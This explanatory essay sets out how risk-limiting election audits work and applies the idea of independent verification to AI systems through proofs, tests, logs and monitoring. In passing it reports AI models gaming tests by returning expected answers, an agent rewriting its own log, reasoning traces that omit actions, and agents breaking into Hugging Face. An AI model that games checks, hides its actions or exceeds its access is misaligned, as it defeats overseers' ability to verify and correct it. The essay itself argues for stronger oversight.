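Paper ballots reveal a wrong result only if someone examines them, and counting them all by hand is slow. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain how a risk-limiting audit can avoid most of that work. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. The audit has four steps:

1. Officials secure the paper ballots and list how many are in each box.
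2. They choose ballots at random. Texas began its first statewide audit in November 2026 by rolling 20 ten-sided dice in public, according to Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. Nobody who had tampered with the count could have known in advance which ballots the dice would select.
3. People read the chosen ballots and compare them with the reported result.
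4. If the evidence is strong enough, the audit stops. Otherwise officials examine more ballots, if necessary all of them, and the full hand count replaces the reported result.

Suppose one of two candidates reportedly won by 55% to 45%, a margin of 10 percentage points, and the risk limit is 10%. In a ballot-polling audit, the auditors check whether a random sample supports the reported winner. They start with a score, T, of 1 and draw one ballot at a time. To allow for small counting errors, they use a share of 54% instead of 55%:

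- For each vote for the reported winner, they multiply T by 2 × 0.54, or 1.08.
- For each vote for the other candidate, they multiply T by 2 × 0.46, or 0.92.
- If T rises above 9.9, they stop. If it falls below 0.011, they count every ballot by hand.

If the first 480 ballots include 264 for the winner and 216 for the loser, T is 1.08²⁶⁴ × 0.92²¹⁶, or about 10, and the audit can stop. If the sample splits evenly, T is only about 0.2, and the auditors have to continue.

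The threshold of 9.9 produces a 10% risk limit because T is unlikely to reach it if the reported winner did not win. In a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply T by 1.08 or by 0.92, which average exactly 1. T therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler still has $1 on average after any number of bets, so the chance of ever reaching $9.90 is at most about one in ten. If the reported winner lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is smaller.

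A comparison audit needs fewer ballots because the auditors check each one against the machine's record of it. At a 10% risk limit, they can stop after checking 4.8 ÷ margin ballots if they find no differences. With a 10-point margin (0.1), that is 48 ballots. Each vote for the loser that the machine recorded for the winner adds another 70.

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballot-polling audit, on average | Comparison audit with no differences |
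|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 120 ballots | 24 ballots |
| 55% | 10 points | 480 ballots | 48 ballots |
| 52% | 4 points | 3,860 ballots | 120 ballots |

The number of ballots an audit needs to check hardly depends on how many were cast. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Barack Obama reportedly received 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a ballot-polling audit could have confirmed his win in the state by checking about 97 ballots.

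The number of ballots an audit must examine can depend heavily on its method. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, while Stark (2023) estimates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

A few hundred ballots are strong evidence for a 12-point lead if they are chosen at random and are the ones voters cast. That was the reported margin in the Senate race audited in Texas, so one critic was mistaken to call the audit "worse than useless" because it examines only a fraction of the votes. Another critic made a more useful demand, that officials publish every record of who had handled the ballots, because the audit depends on those ballots being genuine.

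### What paper records cannot fix

An audit can show that the count matches the paper, but not that the paper matches what voters wanted. This is a problem for ballot-marking devices, which print the ballot for the voter. In Halderman's mock election, only about 6% of voters reported that the machine had changed a vote. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which a third to a half of voters noticed a change. But those machines showed the change on a summary screen, not a printed ballot, and most of the experiments used made-up candidates.

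Something similar happened in a real election in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. Some voters chose "yes" on whether to keep a judge and got a ballot marked "no", or the reverse. The vendor had made a clerical error when it set up the county's machines, and the pre-election tests, which the vendor had helped design, missed it. Douglas Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, described the case to Berghel (2024) in *Election Integrity in the United States*.

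Rivest's definition assumes that enough voters check their ballots. Wallach would rely less on voters and have auditors test the ballot-marking devices at polling places during voting. If a device changed 1% of ballots, 320 tests would have a 96% chance of catching it. Officials could also watch for an unusual number of voters asking for a fresh ballot. Marking ballots by hand avoids the risk of a device changing votes, but some voters with disabilities cannot do it without help.

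The paper ballots also have to be secure. If someone adds, removes or replaces ballots, an audit may confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without good evidence that the ballots are intact. Jones recommends comparing the number of ballots issued with the number cast, and both with the total votes in each race.

An audit also finds a mistake only after the election. In 2022 a voting system in Monmouth County, New Jersey, counted several precincts twice, and officials certified the losing candidate as the winner. *Don't just trust, always verify* (Greenhalgh and Jefferson, 2025) reports that months passed before anyone discovered the error and a recount corrected it. Certifying voting machines before an election is therefore still useful for keeping bad ones out.

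An audit of the count cannot detect some faults. If a confusing layout leads people to overlook a race, as probably happened in Sarasota County, their paper ballots will accurately record that they skipped it. The audit also cannot show whether an electronic poll book kept eligible voters from voting.

### Paper records and audits since 2007

In May 2007 Wagner told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that 27 states used paper records statewide that voters could check, but only 13 of those states audited them. MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, updated in September 2026, reports that every state now conducts some kind of audit of the count. Thirty-six states require traditional audits, which usually check a fixed share of ballots, machines or precincts, and seven require risk-limiting audits. Only Louisiana still uses machines that leave no paper trail, and its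 Secretary of State plans to replace the 35-year-old equipment with a system that produces a paper ballot for every vote.

Other counts are lower. In June 2026, Movement Advancement Project's *Post Election Audits Required* listed 44 states that required an audit, while MIT Election Lab lists every state except Nebraska. Texas officials say 16 other states hold audits like theirs, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026). That figure apparently includes states that have only tried risk-limiting audits or made them optional.

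The number of states is also a poor measure of the quality of the audits, which have no national standard. Jones says officials commonly tell auditors the expected total and let them recount until they "get it right". Greenhalgh and Jefferson, writing for the campaign group Free Speech For People, studied seven closely contested states after the 2024 election. They concluded that Georgia, Nevada and Pennsylvania did not meet the requirements for the risk-limiting audits they claimed to conduct. Michigan certified its results months before its audits. Greenhalgh and Jefferson did not claim any of the results were wrong.

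### AI results that people can check

Rivest and Wack wrote about voting, so applying their idea to AI is an inference. For AI, the question is whether an undetected fault in a model could cause an undetectable error in the result.

A computer-checked proof is the clearest example of a result that can be checked without trusting the software that helped produce it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, helped find it. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*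 (2026).

Nobody has to read the whole proof, which would take one person about 85 working years at the Sequoia team's rate of 100 lines an hour. A small program at the core of Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so people don't need to trust the model that wrote it. They still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no unusual assumptions, but this takes far less reading.

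The checker is also software, so the proof is independent of the model but not of all software. Mathematicians can reduce the remaining risk by using several checkers written by different people and by looking for a shorter proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his computer checks confirmed both the original proof and a later 76,000-line version.

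A checked proof is better than an audited election in one respect, because the computer examines every step rather than a sample. But the check covers only the proof, not what else the model did on the computer while working on it.

Software tests provide a partial check. A test runs a program and compares its output with an answer known to be right, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the program. But if the model can see the tests, it may write code that simply returns the expected answers, as one of the AuditBench models did. Even an honestly written program can pass every test and fail on an input the tests don't cover.

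Laboratory measurements can also check a model's output without relying on the model. If a model suggests a drug to block a certain protein, chemists can make the drug and measure whether it does. But that measurement covers only one effect. A drug that blocks the protein might still damage patients' livers after a year.

People can sometimes create a separate record before a model starts work. For example, a customer of a coding assistant could copy all the files somewhere the assistant cannot reach. Comparing the files afterwards would reveal every deletion, whatever the assistant reported, and the customer could restore anything missing. For deleted files, this is much like strong software independence. Someone would still have to decide whether the user had permitted each deletion. The copy also would not help if the assistant had sent an embarrassing email.

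### Where AI has no equivalent

Open-ended advice can't be checked against a separate record of the right answer. A family that asks a chatbot whether to move an elderly parent into a care home will never learn how the other choice would have turned out. Experts could grade the advice, but they might disagree. A second model could give its own answer, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Rivest had a similar doubt about running voting systems from several vendors side by side. He thought this was impractical and unlikely to remove the dependence on software.

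In a long agent task, people may be able to check the result but not how the agent produced it. Suppose an agent spends a day reorganising a company's accounts. An accountant who checks only the final figures could confirm that they are correct, but would not find out whether the agent had opened confidential files or given itself access to another system.

Other harms appear too late for a quick check like counting paper ballots on election night. A chatbot may make some users emotionally dependent over many months, while much else in their lives also changes.

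Election auditors also have an easier task because they only need to establish who won. If the margin is 100,000 votes, a few hundred mistakes would not change the result, so a small sample of ballots is enough. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers once in a million tasks, even that one break-in matters, and a random sample of a few hundred tasks would almost certainly miss it.

### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

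When investigators have no right answer to compare with, they can at least look at what the AI did. A log can list every file an agent opened, every command it ran and every message it sent. Such a log would reveal the confidential files in the accounting example, but not whether advice about a care home was good.

A log is much stronger evidence if the agent cannot change it. An agent that controls its own computer might be able to rewrite its log, as the Princeton group's program did, so a separate computer should keep the log. A model's written reasoning is not a substitute, because the model produces it and may leave things out, as happened in Google's training run.

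The company could change the log too. If it sent a hash of each day's log to an outside body, that body could later detect any changes without seeing customers' conversations, but it couldn't tell whether the log was complete or accurate in the first place.

Somebody also has to read the logs. OpenAI missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing before they broke into Hugging Face. People cannot read every output, but companies can use software to flag suspicious ones. They then depend on that software, which may have faults, so they should also read a random sample of the sessions it did not flag to estimate how much it misses.

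Incident reports can provide evidence from outside the company, including evidence of harms that no monitor was designed to find. But they depend on people noticing a problem and reporting it, and most voters in Halderman's mock election did not. The number of reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people used the product and how many reports are normal. If customers usually report 20 wrongly deleted files per million sessions, and that rises to 60 after an update, the company has good reason to investigate, though it can't tell from either figure how many files the assistant actually deleted by mistake.

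AI audits differ most from election audits in who controls the records. Public officials keep the paper ballots, so a vendor cannot decide whether anyone counts them. This arrangement is imperfect because election officials also oversee the audit in most states. New Mexico has an independent auditor work with them.

An AI company usually controls its own logs, including how long they are kept and who may see them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided what METR's investigators could examine. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

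AI companies have a good reason not to publish their logs, which contain people's private conversations. Business customers can keep their own copies of what they send to a model and what it returns, and the AI company cannot edit those copies. They would not cover models that the company uses only internally. For those models, a law could require the company to keep its logs for a set period and let a regulator or court examine them after an incident.
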